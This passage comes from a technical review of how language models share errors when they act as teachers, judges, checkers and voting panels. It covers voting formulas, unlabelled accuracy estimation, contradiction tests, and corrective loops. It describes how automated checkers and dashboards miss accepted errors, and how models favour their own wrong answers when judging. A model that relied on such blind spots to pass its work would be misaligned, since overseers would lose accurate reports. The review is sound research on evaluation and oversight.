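| False claims both accept, mass-mean probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims both accept, logistic probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation with both probes, but it reduced shared errors only slightly with one and not at all with the other. This was partly because two families had only one model each. Those models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, the logistic probe's shared error rate was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs. The mass-mean probe's rate was still lower for mixed pairs (8.9%, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs), but among models of similar size the difference was no longer distinguishable from chance.

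Mixing families helps so little because it lowers only the correlation term in the formula for shared errors. Excluding the two single-model families, that term fell from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims with the mass-mean probe. The independent term, $p_1p_2$, stayed at about 5%, because mixing families does not make either model more accurate. For comparison, the shared error rates of individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

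These results come from probes, but measurements of models' written answers also show a small family effect. Liu found an average error correlation of 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. Repeated samples from a single model had a correlation of 0.68. Using a second model therefore lowered the correlation more than choosing that model from another family did.

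A more accurate partner lowers both parts of the formula, so it can share fewer errors even if its mistakes are more correlated with the teacher's. Suppose a teacher gets 10% of 10,000 yes/no questions wrong, and the builder can choose among three partners:

| Partner's error rate | Error correlation with the teacher | Shared errors | Agreed answers | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
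| 20% | 0.25 | 500 | 8,000 | 6.3% |
| 20% | 0.15 | 380 | 7,760 | 4.9% |
| 5% | 0.50 | 377 | 9,254 | 4.1% |

The accurate partner has twice the error correlation of the partner in the top row but shares about a quarter fewer errors with the teacher. A partner with a 20% error rate would need a correlation of just under 0.15 to share that few, and all the averages above are higher. Because the accurate partner has a 5% error rate, it can share at most 500 errors with the teacher, however similar the two models are.

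Gorbett and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice. On a set of short factual claims, the pair of models with the least correlated errors jointly accepted 4.9% of the false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs contained weaker models, whose extra errors outweighed the benefit of lower correlation.

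A builder with access to the 5% model should also consider making it the teacher. The pair would still share 377 errors, but when the two models disagreed, the pipeline would use the more accurate model's answer. Disagreement would expose only 123 of that model's 500 errors, a smaller share than in the other two pairs, because it is hard to catch a model's errors with a less accurate checker. The answers the pair agreed on would still contain fewer errors than with either of the other partners.

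Differences between the two models matter more when the aim is to teach the student something new. Goel and colleagues trained students on labels from smaller teachers that had already learned the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Students improved more on tasks where the two models had been less similar, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Much of this correlation reflected differences in accuracy between teacher and student, and it fell to −0.35 once the researchers controlled for them.

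The students did learn from their teachers. They correctly answered 42% of the test questions that the teacher got right and that they would have got wrong even after training on the true labels. A teacher that correctly answers questions the student would miss can therefore be valuable in training, even if a more accurate teacher would leave fewer shared errors in the answers on which the two models agree.

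### Choosing a partner without a biased judge

When a builder lacks labels and uses a strong model to grade the candidates, the scores favour candidates that make the same mistakes as the grader. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for scoring others and found that this inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company. It also lowered the scores of more accurate models, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong.

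Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when models graded free-text answers without a key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model answered 51% correctly and the smaller Qwen model 41%. For all nine judges, models that resembled the judge tended to get higher scores than their accuracy justified.

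A builder therefore needs to test each candidate for the second model on questions with trusted answers, measuring how many errors it shares with the teacher and what fraction of their agreed answers are wrong. A candidate's maker and general benchmark scores can help narrow the list, but they do not determine either figure. Gorbett and colleagues derive a minimum number of shared errors from contradictions alone, without labels, but this minimum cannot rank candidates reliably because it leaves out an unknown fraction of the shared errors.

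### How much more models add

Adding more models to a panel quickly brings diminishing returns if their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this with the effective number of votes, a formula from survey sampling. For $k$ models with an average error correlation of $\bar r$ between pairs:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

The effective number of independent votes, $n_{\text{eff}}$, equals the number of models when their errors are independent and falls to 1 when their errors are perfectly correlated. A teacher and a student with an error correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.3 independent votes.

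Kohli tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. On 1,000 questions the average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five of them would provide 1.96, and an unlimited number of such models could not exceed $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

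All nine models gave the same answer on 319 questions, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Every model was wrong on 51 questions, including those 29.

The ambiguity of some questions does not explain the result. On the 179 questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the effective number of votes was still only 2.67. Kohli also simulated independent judges whose accuracy varied with question difficulty, measured by human disagreement. Their majority vote was about 94% accurate, compared with 72% for the actual panel. Difficulty of this kind accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel and fully independent judges. Models may still find some questions hard that people find easy, so the simulation does not rule out difficulty as a cause.

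Choosing models from different companies did not make their errors independent. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the remaining seven amounted to 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the original nine models did. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

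The best single model nearly matched the panel on one set of sentence questions (71.8% against 72.0%) and beat it on the other two (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). More elaborate voting methods barely improved the panel's scores. Weighting each model by its accuracy, measured with the true labels, added at most 0.2 points on these sets.

Finding the best model takes labels too, so a vote is still reasonable for a builder who has none. A builder with some labelled questions would probably gain more from using them to find the best model than from adding a sixth or seventh judge. The effective number of votes helps a builder decide when to stop adding models, but it does not predict the vote's accuracy, which also depends on how accurate the models are and whether their wrong answers match.

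### Where consensus works well

Agreement between models can still be better at identifying correct answers than a model trained to check them. Liu compared the four-model panel with four trained verifiers, models that learn from labelled solutions to score new ones. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and each method chose one. Each panel member solved the problem once without seeing these solutions, and the panel method chose the solution whose answer had the most support.

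| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the 12 solutions | 95.2% | 33.3% |
| Four trained verifiers | 92.8–95.6% | 26.8–32.3% |
| Four-model panel | 96.6% | 35.9% |
| Best possible choice | 98.6% | 53.0% |

The panel had the highest score on both tests and clearly beat three of the four verifiers on each. Its lead over the strongest verifier could be due to chance on both tests, as could its lead over the majority vote on GPQA. Most of the verifiers specialised in maths, so the science questions put them at a disadvantage. Still, the panel did at least as well as the verifiers on maths, and it needed no labelled training data.

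The panel's agreement also helped show which answers to trust. On MATH-500, all four models agreed on 85% of the problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time, so accepting every unanimous answer would let through errors far more often.

These results seem to conflict with those of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who found that no form of voting reliably beat a single sample. They took 25 samples from each of five open models on four sets of yes/no questions and tried five ways of combining them, including weighting each answer by the model's stated confidence. On questions about events after the models' training, every method performed at chance.

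The form of the questions explains much of the difference, since wrong answers can scatter on maths problems but not on yes/no questions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the success of voting in maths to automatic checkers that filter out wrong answers, but Liu's panel succeeded without a checker. Denisov-Blanch's own figures are also evidence of scattering. On AIME, a maths contest with whole-number answers, when the most common answer to a problem was wrong, it made up between 20% and 63% of the wrong responses, depending on the model. On MATH, the range was 65% to 87%.

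Even in maths, the benefit of using different models varied. Liu compared panels of different models with repeated samples from one model, holding panel size and average accuracy equal. The mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, but had almost no advantage on AIME 2025 or GPQA. Liu also notes that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the models' abilities are very unequal.

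### Keeping the models' answers separate

All these measurements assume that the models answer separately. Some systems let them discuss a question first, which makes them agree more often but makes their agreement less informative. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, using medical exam questions in English and Vietnamese. Three copies of one model, each playing a different specialist, analysed a question and voted. Another call to the model summarised their analyses in a short report, which the three copies read before voting again. The model then gave a final answer.

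Unanimous votes became more common after the consultation with every model and on both exams. Before the consultation, the level of agreement distinguished right final answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 62 to 69, where 50 is chance. Afterwards, the AUROC was 54 to 57. Agreement was therefore a modest warning signal at first, and the consultation removed most of its value.

The votes cast before the discussion explain why. On the English questions, when the three copies agreed from the start and still agreed at the end, their answer was right 81% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. When they started out split two to one and then became unanimous, it was right only 58% to 63% of the time. A pipeline that recorded only the final vote would treat these two groups as equally reliable.

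When one copy had the correct answer and the other two agreed on a wrong one, the dissenting copy switched to the wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases. The loss of information also occurred on the Vietnamese questions when the researchers used three different models, and when the copies read each other's full analyses instead of the report. Choosing more varied models does not prevent this loss if they can see each other's answers before voting.

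The discussion did not make up for this with better answers. On the English questions, a majority vote of five separate samples was 1 to 4.4 points more accurate than the full consultation for all three models tested, and it took five model calls instead of nine.

Builders who want the models to discuss their answers can still record their separate votes first and use those to decide which answers need review. With Qwen3-32B on the English questions, Nguyen and colleagues set aside the 20% of answers with the least agreement. Of the remaining answers, 15.5% were wrong when the researchers ranked by the votes after discussion, and 10.2% when they ranked by the votes before it. The system could also skip the discussion whenever the first three votes were unanimous. This reduced the average number of calls from nine to between 4.5 and 7, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full procedure.

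## What unlabelled data can and cannot show

Measuring shared errors requires questions with trusted answers, which many pipelines lack. Unlabelled answers can prove that two models share some errors, but never that they share only a few. Methods that seem to prove that few errors are shared rely on an assumption about how the errors arise.

### Why agreement cannot limit the risk

Suppose a teacher and a student each judge 100 claims, and both accept the same 60. The models share no errors on those 60 claims if all of them are true, and 60 errors if all of them are false. The verdicts are identical in both cases, so no calculation on the verdicts can tell them apart. Gorbett and colleagues prove this for pairs of opposite claims. Swapping which claim in a pair is true turns agreement on the truth into a shared error without changing any observation. A builder who has only the verdicts therefore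 cannot rule out that every answer the models agree on is wrong.

A builder can reasonably rule out that capable models are wrong about everything, but only by using outside knowledge about the models. Vague knowledge does not help much. If the builder assumes only that each model answers more than half of a set of yes/no questions correctly, almost half of the answers the models agree on could still be wrong.

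Adding models does not solve the problem. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) considers panels of models that label items, for example by marking comments as toxic or harmless. It proves that if the models' errors can depend on each other in any way, every possible share of toxic comments, from 0% to 100%, fits every pattern of verdicts. This holds even if we assume that toxic comments get at least as many "toxic" votes as harmless ones, because the two kinds could still get equal numbers. However much data there is, a method whose 95% confidence interval is valid in all these cases must return the whole range at least 90% of the time. The same proof covers a panel that checks a model's answers, with "wrong" in place of "toxic".

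Some outside measurement of accuracy makes a useful range possible. Let $w$ be the share of comments that the panel flags. If labelled tests show that it flags at least a share $a$ of toxic comments and passes at least a share $b$ of harmless ones, the share of toxic comments, $\theta$, satisfies:

$$\frac{w+b-1}{b} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{w}{a}$$

For example, if the panel flags 20% of comments, catches at least 80% of the toxic ones and passes at least 90% of the harmless ones, between 11% and 25% of the comments are toxic. In a test with three models, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer roughly halved the width of the range by recording which model gave which verdict instead of just counting votes. Builders should therefore keep each model's verdicts, even if the pipeline uses only the total.

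### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Some older methods give precise error rates without any labels. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the best-known one in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They designed it for patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows which is right. The method starts with a guess at each observer's error rates and uses it to work out how likely each possible answer is. It then re-estimates the error rates from those likelihoods and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

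The usual version of this method assumes that the observers' errors are independent once the true answer is known. Correlated errors violate this assumption.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), set out a simpler calculation that shows how much depends on it. Two models agree on a yes/no question when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $a_{12}$ depends on their error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their shared error rate $s$:

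$$a_{12} = 1 - p_1 - p_2 + 2s$$

A builder can observe $a_{12}$ but none of the three quantities on the right. If the errors are independent, $s$ equals $p_1p_2$, which leaves two unknowns. A third model adds one unknown and two more agreement rates, so there are now three equations for three error rates. The solution for the first model is:

$$1-2p_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}}$$

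The equations also have a second solution, in which each error rate $p$ becomes $1-p$. A panel that is right 90% of the time and a panel that is wrong 90% of the time produce the same agreement rates, so the method must assume that the models do better than chance.

### How the estimates go wrong

The earlier teacher and student have error rates of 10% and 20%. If a third model also has an error rate of 20%, and all three models' errors are independent, the teacher agrees with each of the other models on 74% of questions, and those two agree with each other on 68%. The formula then recovers all three error rates exactly.

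Now suppose that the error correlation between every pair is 0.5. The agreement rates rise to 86% and 84%. The formula attributes the extra agreement to accuracy, so its estimates are far too low:

| | Actual | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error rate | 10% | 6.3% |
| Student's error rate | 20% | 8.8% |
| Errors the teacher and student share, per 10,000 questions | 800 | 56 |
| Their agreed answers that are wrong | 9.3% | 0.6% |

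The method misses 93% of the shared errors. The builder cannot detect this failure from the three agreement rates, because the wrong estimates reproduce them exactly.

In other cases the formula gives impossible results, such as complex numbers or negative error rates. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) uses these failures to reject panels whose errors are highly correlated. But a panel that passes this check can still have correlated errors, as the example shows.

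Gorbett and colleagues tested Dawid and Skene's method on real models. Two models cannot share more errors than the better one makes, so the lower of their estimated error rates should be an upper limit on their shared error rate. With the models' text answers, the actual shared error rate exceeded this limit in 132 of 379 combinations of model pair and data set. The worst results were on a set of film reviews, where the limit was too low for 51 of 78 pairs.

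Guarantees for co-training, in which two learners study different parts of each example, have the same weakness. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (2001), proved that the learners' disagreement rate limits their error rates if the two parts are independent given the true label. Suppose that when the second learner gives a certain label, the first gives a different one 5% of the time. With plenty of data, the upper bound on the first learner's error rate for that label is $0.05/(0.95-0.05)$, or about 5.6%.

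Without independence, this limit can be meaningless. If two copies of one model always give the same answer, the limit would put their error rate at about zero, however often they were wrong. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is at best approximately true in practice. Even when it holds, they need a few labelled examples to match the learners' categories to the true labels.

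Knowing each model's accuracy does not make it safe to assume independence either. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three models, two of which have similar training data and often make the same mistakes. One method uses the correct accuracy for all three but treats their votes as independent. It therefore counts the two similar models' agreement as two separate pieces of evidence, and chooses the opposite label from a method that accounts for the dependence.

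Several researchers have tried to relax the assumption. For $N$ models with dependent errors, there are $2^N - 1$ unknown error rates but only $2^N - N - 1$ agreement rates, so many solutions fit. Platanios and colleagues choose the solution with the least dependence between errors. Their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on two data sets. One data set came from a system whose classifiers were designed to use different evidence, such as the spelling of a phrase and the words around it, which probably made the assumption more realistic. In the example above, their method would return the same wrong figures, because a solution with no dependence fits the agreement rates.

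*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) describes a method meant to estimate how far an outside set of reference labels shares the errors of a panel of models. The method compares the panel with the labels and assumes that a single common cause explains why the errors are correlated. The paper acknowledges that this assumption cannot be tested, and every real panel it examined failed a preliminary check of the statistical model.

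*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) makes no assumption and lists every set of error rates that fits the verdicts. Disagreement rules out some of these sets. If two models disagree on 14% of questions, at least one is wrong on each of those questions, so their error rates must add up to at least 14%. But this gives no minimum for the errors they share.

### What contradictions can certify

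A builder can prove that some shared errors exist, without knowing which claims are false, by giving the models opposite claims. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Each model judges the two claims separately. Exactly one claim is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim.

The share of pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, because the shared error rate cannot be lower. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of these pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so the test confirms 6 shared errors. In the other 4, at most one model contradicts itself, so the test misses the shared error. For example, both models may accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks the same as two correct answers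 when the claims are unlabelled.

The test also gives a minimum for the share of agreements that are wrong. Suppose the models accept at least one claim in common on 90 of the 100 pairs. At least 6 of these 90 agreements (6.7%) must then involve a shared error, though the actual number is 10 (11.1%). The upper limit is still 100%, because the other 84 agreements would all be errors if the opposite claim were true in each pair. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no other calculation on the unlabelled verdicts can raise the minimum without an assumption about which claims are true.

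Their study used 15 open models with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. The five data sets covered simple facts (Geometry of Truth), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), questions about passages (BoolQ), whether one text implies another (RTE) and the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB). This gave 498 combinations of model pair and data set. For each claim, the researchers measured the model's probability of answering "yes" without any reasoning first. They compared this probability with the outputs of the two kinds of probe, which read the model's internal activations.

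They ran the contradiction test on four of the data sets, because TruthfulQA's answers do not form pairs of opposites. It certified these shares of the errors that pairs of models shared:

| Source of the verdicts | Geometry of Truth | BoolQ | RTE | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Text answers with a stricter threshold for "yes" | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Mass-mean probe | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |
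| Logistic probe | 48% | 37% | 39% | 37% |

The test did best on the ordinary text answers largely because the models answered "yes" too often. A model that accepts almost everything will often accept both a claim and its opposite. The second row uses the stricter threshold described earlier, matched here to the mass-mean probe. At that threshold, the test caught fewer than half of the shared errors on three of the four data sets.

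Training the probes on both claims in each pair encouraged them to give consistent answers, which made their shared errors harder to catch. On BoolQ, in 73% of the errors shared by a pair of mass-mean probes, both probes accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. When the researchers trained these probes on only one claim from each pair, the share of shared errors that the test could certify rose from 5% to 20%.

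A low floor can therefore mean either that the models share few errors or that they are consistently wrong. A pipeline could reduce its floor to zero by discarding every answer that involves a contradiction, but errors that produce no contradiction would remain. The floor is most useful for measuring how many shared errors such a filter would remove.

The remainder can be large. With the stricter threshold, when a typical pair of models gave the same text answer, that answer was wrong 8% to 37% of the time, depending on the data set (BoolQ, RTE or IMDB). The test could certify only 2% to 11%.

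The guarantee also requires exactly one true claim in every pair. If a model generates the opposites, it may produce a pair such as "Tea is popular in Britain" and "Coffee is popular in Britain". Both claims are true, so two models that correctly accept them would appear to share an error. A builder should check a sample of the pairs before relying on the floor.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

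Repeated samples from one model have the same limitation, because a model can keep giving the same wrong answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if it is the model's first choice and all 15 further samples have the same meaning, even if the wording differs. If any sample has a different meaning, they call the error inconsistent.

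They tested four kinds of error detector on science and trivia questions, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One detector, semantic entropy, samples ten answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how spread out the groups are. The others used the probability of the answer, the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true, and a probe trained on labelled examples. Tan and colleagues also tested a version of the probe that added the activations of a second model as it read the same answer. The table gives the range of AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance:

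| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors, but it fell to around chance or below on self-consistent ones. This is partly a result of the definition, since a method that measures variation cannot find errors that do not vary. The other results are more informative because they show that a model often assigns a high probability to its repeated errors and judges them to be true.

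Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If that pattern holds for today's much stronger models, resampling will find a shrinking share of their errors.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, investigated why wrong samples agree so strongly. They used GPT-4.1 answers collected by Ding, with several sets of 50 samples for many of the questions. To study the agreement within one set, they used the other sets for the same question to estimate how likely the model was to give each wrong answer, then simulated independent samples with those probabilities. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement seen in wrong majorities on the multiple-choice science questions, and 59% to 78% on competition maths. Most of this agreement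 therefore came from a stable tendency to give particular wrong answers, and drawing more samples would only confirm that tendency.

### Which signals still help

Zhang and colleagues found that agreement among samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85. This agreement can help a builder decide which answers to check first, but it cannot show that an answer is safe to accept.

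Rewording the question exposes some repeated errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose questions that models consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then added context, such as a child asking for help with a school project. The models then got some of the questions wrong, and made between 10% and 40% of these errors with high certainty. A builder who also asked the question directly would see the answer change.

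Rewording works less well on misconceptions. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that most errors on TruthfulQA persisted across different prompts, while errors on a medical test far more often seemed to be guesses that varied. In Ding's study, graduate students wrote their own prompts for the same questions. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried the question, meaning at least 80% of its samples agreed and at most 30% were correct. Only two or three students tried each question on average, so more varied prompts might have exposed some of these errors.

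Probes of a model's activations gave the best results on self-consistent errors, but they need labelled examples and work less well on unfamiliar material. When Tan and colleagues trained the probe on one data set and tested it on the other, its AUROC on self-consistent errors was 0.69 to 0.79. Adding the second model raised this to between 0.79 and 0.88. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) trained probes specifically for confident errors on questions the model could answer correctly, and these beat general methods by 1 to 5 percentage points.

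A second model helps because it does not share many of the first model's self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This is compatible with the 60% match rate that Kim and colleagues found on four-option tests, because their figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. The 9.6% figure covers all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama could answer.

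The second model's ability mattered more than its family. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a small second model raised this to 0.836 if it was also a Qwen model and 0.845 if it was a Llama model. Adding a large one raised it to 0.869 for Qwen and 0.879 for Llama. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) proposes a version without a probe, which pools samples from several models and measures how much the answers vary.

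Neither approach solves the problem of shared errors. If every model in the pool repeats the same wrong answer, the pooled samples look as certain as they would if it were right. The combined probe might still detect the error from the models' activations, but Tan and colleagues did not test it separately on errors that both models repeat.

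## Training only on cases where the models disagree

A pipeline without labels can still train the student on disagreements. When a stronger model rejects the student's answer, it supplies a better one for the student to learn from. This can make the student more accurate, but the student gets no corrections for wrong answers that the stronger model accepts. The number of rejections can therefore fall while those errors continue to reach users.

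### A corrective loop, round by round

Each round of a corrective loop has four steps:

1. The student answers a new batch of questions.
2. A stronger model, the checker, accepts or rejects each answer.
3. A teacher, often the same model as the checker, writes a new answer to each rejected question, and users receive this answer instead of the student's.
4. The student trains on the teacher's new answers.

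Suppose the student answers 10,000 new questions per round and initially gets 2,000 of them wrong. The checker accepts 40% of these wrong answers, so the blind-spot rate is 0.4. Assume also that the checker accepts every right answer and that the teacher is always right. Each round of training halves the errors that the checker can detect and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Round | Student's wrong answers | Rejected | Accepted | Blind-spot rate |
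|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 40% |
| 2 | 1,400 | 600 | 800 | 57% |
| 3 | 1,100 | 300 | 800 | 73% |
| 4 | 950 | 150 | 800 | 84% |

By round 4 the student makes fewer than half as many errors as at the start, and rejections have fallen by seven eighths. Users still receive 800 wrong answers per round, because training has removed only errors that the checker was already catching.

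### The conjectured error floor

In practice the teacher makes mistakes too, so wrong answers reach users in two ways. Let $q_t$ be the student's error rate in round $t$ and $\beta_t$ the blind-spot rate. The delivered error rate, $\varepsilon_t$, is then:

$$\varepsilon_t = q_t\beta_t + \Pr(\text{checker rejects and teacher is wrong})$$

The product $q_t\beta_t$ is the share of questions on which the checker accepts a wrong answer. The other term, the teacher's errors on rejected questions, tends to shrink as rejections become rarer. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju conjecture in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* that the accepted errors remain, so that delivered error levels off near $q_0\beta_0$, the initial error rate times the initial blind-spot rate. In the example, this floor is $0.2 \times 0.4$, or 8%.

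The true floor may be lower, because a student that learns a general skill from its corrections may also stop making some of the errors that the checker accepts. Suppose that for every detected error training removes, it also removes $\gamma$ accepted errors on average. Training eventually removes all the detected errors, which make up $q_0(1-\beta_0)$ of the questions, so the floor becomes:

$$\varepsilon_\infty = q_0\beta_0 - \gamma\,q_0(1-\beta_0)$$

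With $\gamma = 0.5$, the example's floor falls from 8% to 2%. The formula assumes that the checker always misses the same kinds of error and that the teacher's errors become negligible.

### Checking an answer and answering separately

The same accounting applies whether a checker sees the student's answer before judging it or, as in the earlier examples, the disagreement trigger compares answers that the two models gave separately. When two models answer yes/no questions separately, the teacher misses a student's error exactly when it makes the same error, so the blind-spot rate is $s/p_2$, the shared error rate divided by the student's error rate. In the earlier example with an error correlation of 0.5, this is 800 out of 2,000, or 0.4, as in round 1 of the table. The conjectured floor $q_0\beta_0$ is then the initial shared error rate.

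When the teacher and student answer separately, they cannot share more errors than the teacher makes. A checker's own accuracy does not set a similar limit on how many errors it lets through, because it may accept wrong answers to questions that it would have answered correctly itself.

Checking is especially unreliable when a model judges its own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. They also judged one another's wrong answers without being told which model had written them. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own.

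Hiding the answer didn't solve the problem. When a model solved the question again from scratch, its new answer matched or was compatible with the original error 79% of the time. The researchers also fed the verdicts back to the models for five rounds, without training them. Depending on the data set, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the checker's approval. A different model would probably catch more errors, since all six models were biased specifically towards their own.

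### How the blind spot changes with the models

Rajput and colleagues measured the blind-spot rate on maths problems with known answers. They hid the answers from the checker and used them only for scoring. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the checkers were older OpenAI models.

When GPT-4o mini checked answers to GSM8K, the school maths test, the blind-spot rate rose from 0.12 for the smallest student to 0.55 for the 14-billion-parameter student. The rates for the three largest students, all with at least 7 billion parameters, were too close to rank. Because the checker stayed the same, Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to subtler errors by the better students. The checker does not necessarily accept more errors in total from better students, because they also make fewer errors.

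*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend when 15 models checked one another's solutions. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to detect, while strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the steps of harder, open-ended maths solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro detected errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than each other's.

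Faulty reference answers could again explain part of the trend. A larger share of a strong student's recorded errors are correct answers that were marked wrong, and a good checker accepts them.

Stronger checkers miss fewer errors but send more questions to the teacher. On 200 hard problems from MATH, with the 7-billion-parameter student, the blind-spot rate was 0.42 for GPT-4o mini, 0.05 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for GPT-5 mini. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the student's answers, although only 39% were wrong. Rajput and colleagues conclude that using a better checker loses the savings the cascade was meant to provide.

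Most of those rejections were justified, however. The student got 78 of the 200 problems wrong, and GPT-4.1 caught about 74 of these errors. It rejected 92 answers in all, so about 18 of the rejected answers were right. Even a perfect checker would have escalated 39% of the problems, so the high cost came mainly from using a weak student on hard problems.

Some checkers reject far too many right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checking methods, cites one that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones, on test sets with artificially corrupted answers. A builder needs to measure both rates before choosing a checker.

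### What the checker's dashboard misses

Rajput and colleagues also ran the whole loop on GSM8K, with the 7-billion-parameter student and GPT-4o mini as the checker. Without using labels, their dashboard estimated the error rate among delivered answers as the share that the checker would reject. The estimate was about 3% in every round, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

The estimate stayed low because the checker had already accepted every student answer that reached users. If it accepted them again, it could reject only the teacher's replacements. The dashboard therefore could not show the errors the checker had accepted, however many there were.

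The true error rate rose because training made the student worse. Without training, delivered error stayed near 13%. Training produced no improvement in any tested combination of student, with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters, and teacher, including one teacher from the student's own model family among the three tried. With repeated training, the student's error rate eventually approached 100% as its output format broke down. Some of the measured error may therefore come from formatting, since the GSM8K scoring required an exact match with the reference answer.

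Each of these results comes from a single training run. Another run might not repeat the rise from 14% to 32%, but variation between runs is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the dashboard and the true error rate. The blind-spot measurements involved no training, so this limitation does not affect them.

Other loops have improved the weaker model. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this without changing the model's weights. When the strong model takes over a question, it also writes a general strategy for solving that kind of problem, and the system adds this strategy to the weak model's prompt when a similar question arrives. This raised the weak model's accuracy by up to 33% and reduced calls to the strong model by up to 48%. The approach is more stable than retraining, but like retraining, it learns nothing from a wrong answer when the system doesn't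 hand the question to the strong model.

### Testing the floor in a simulation

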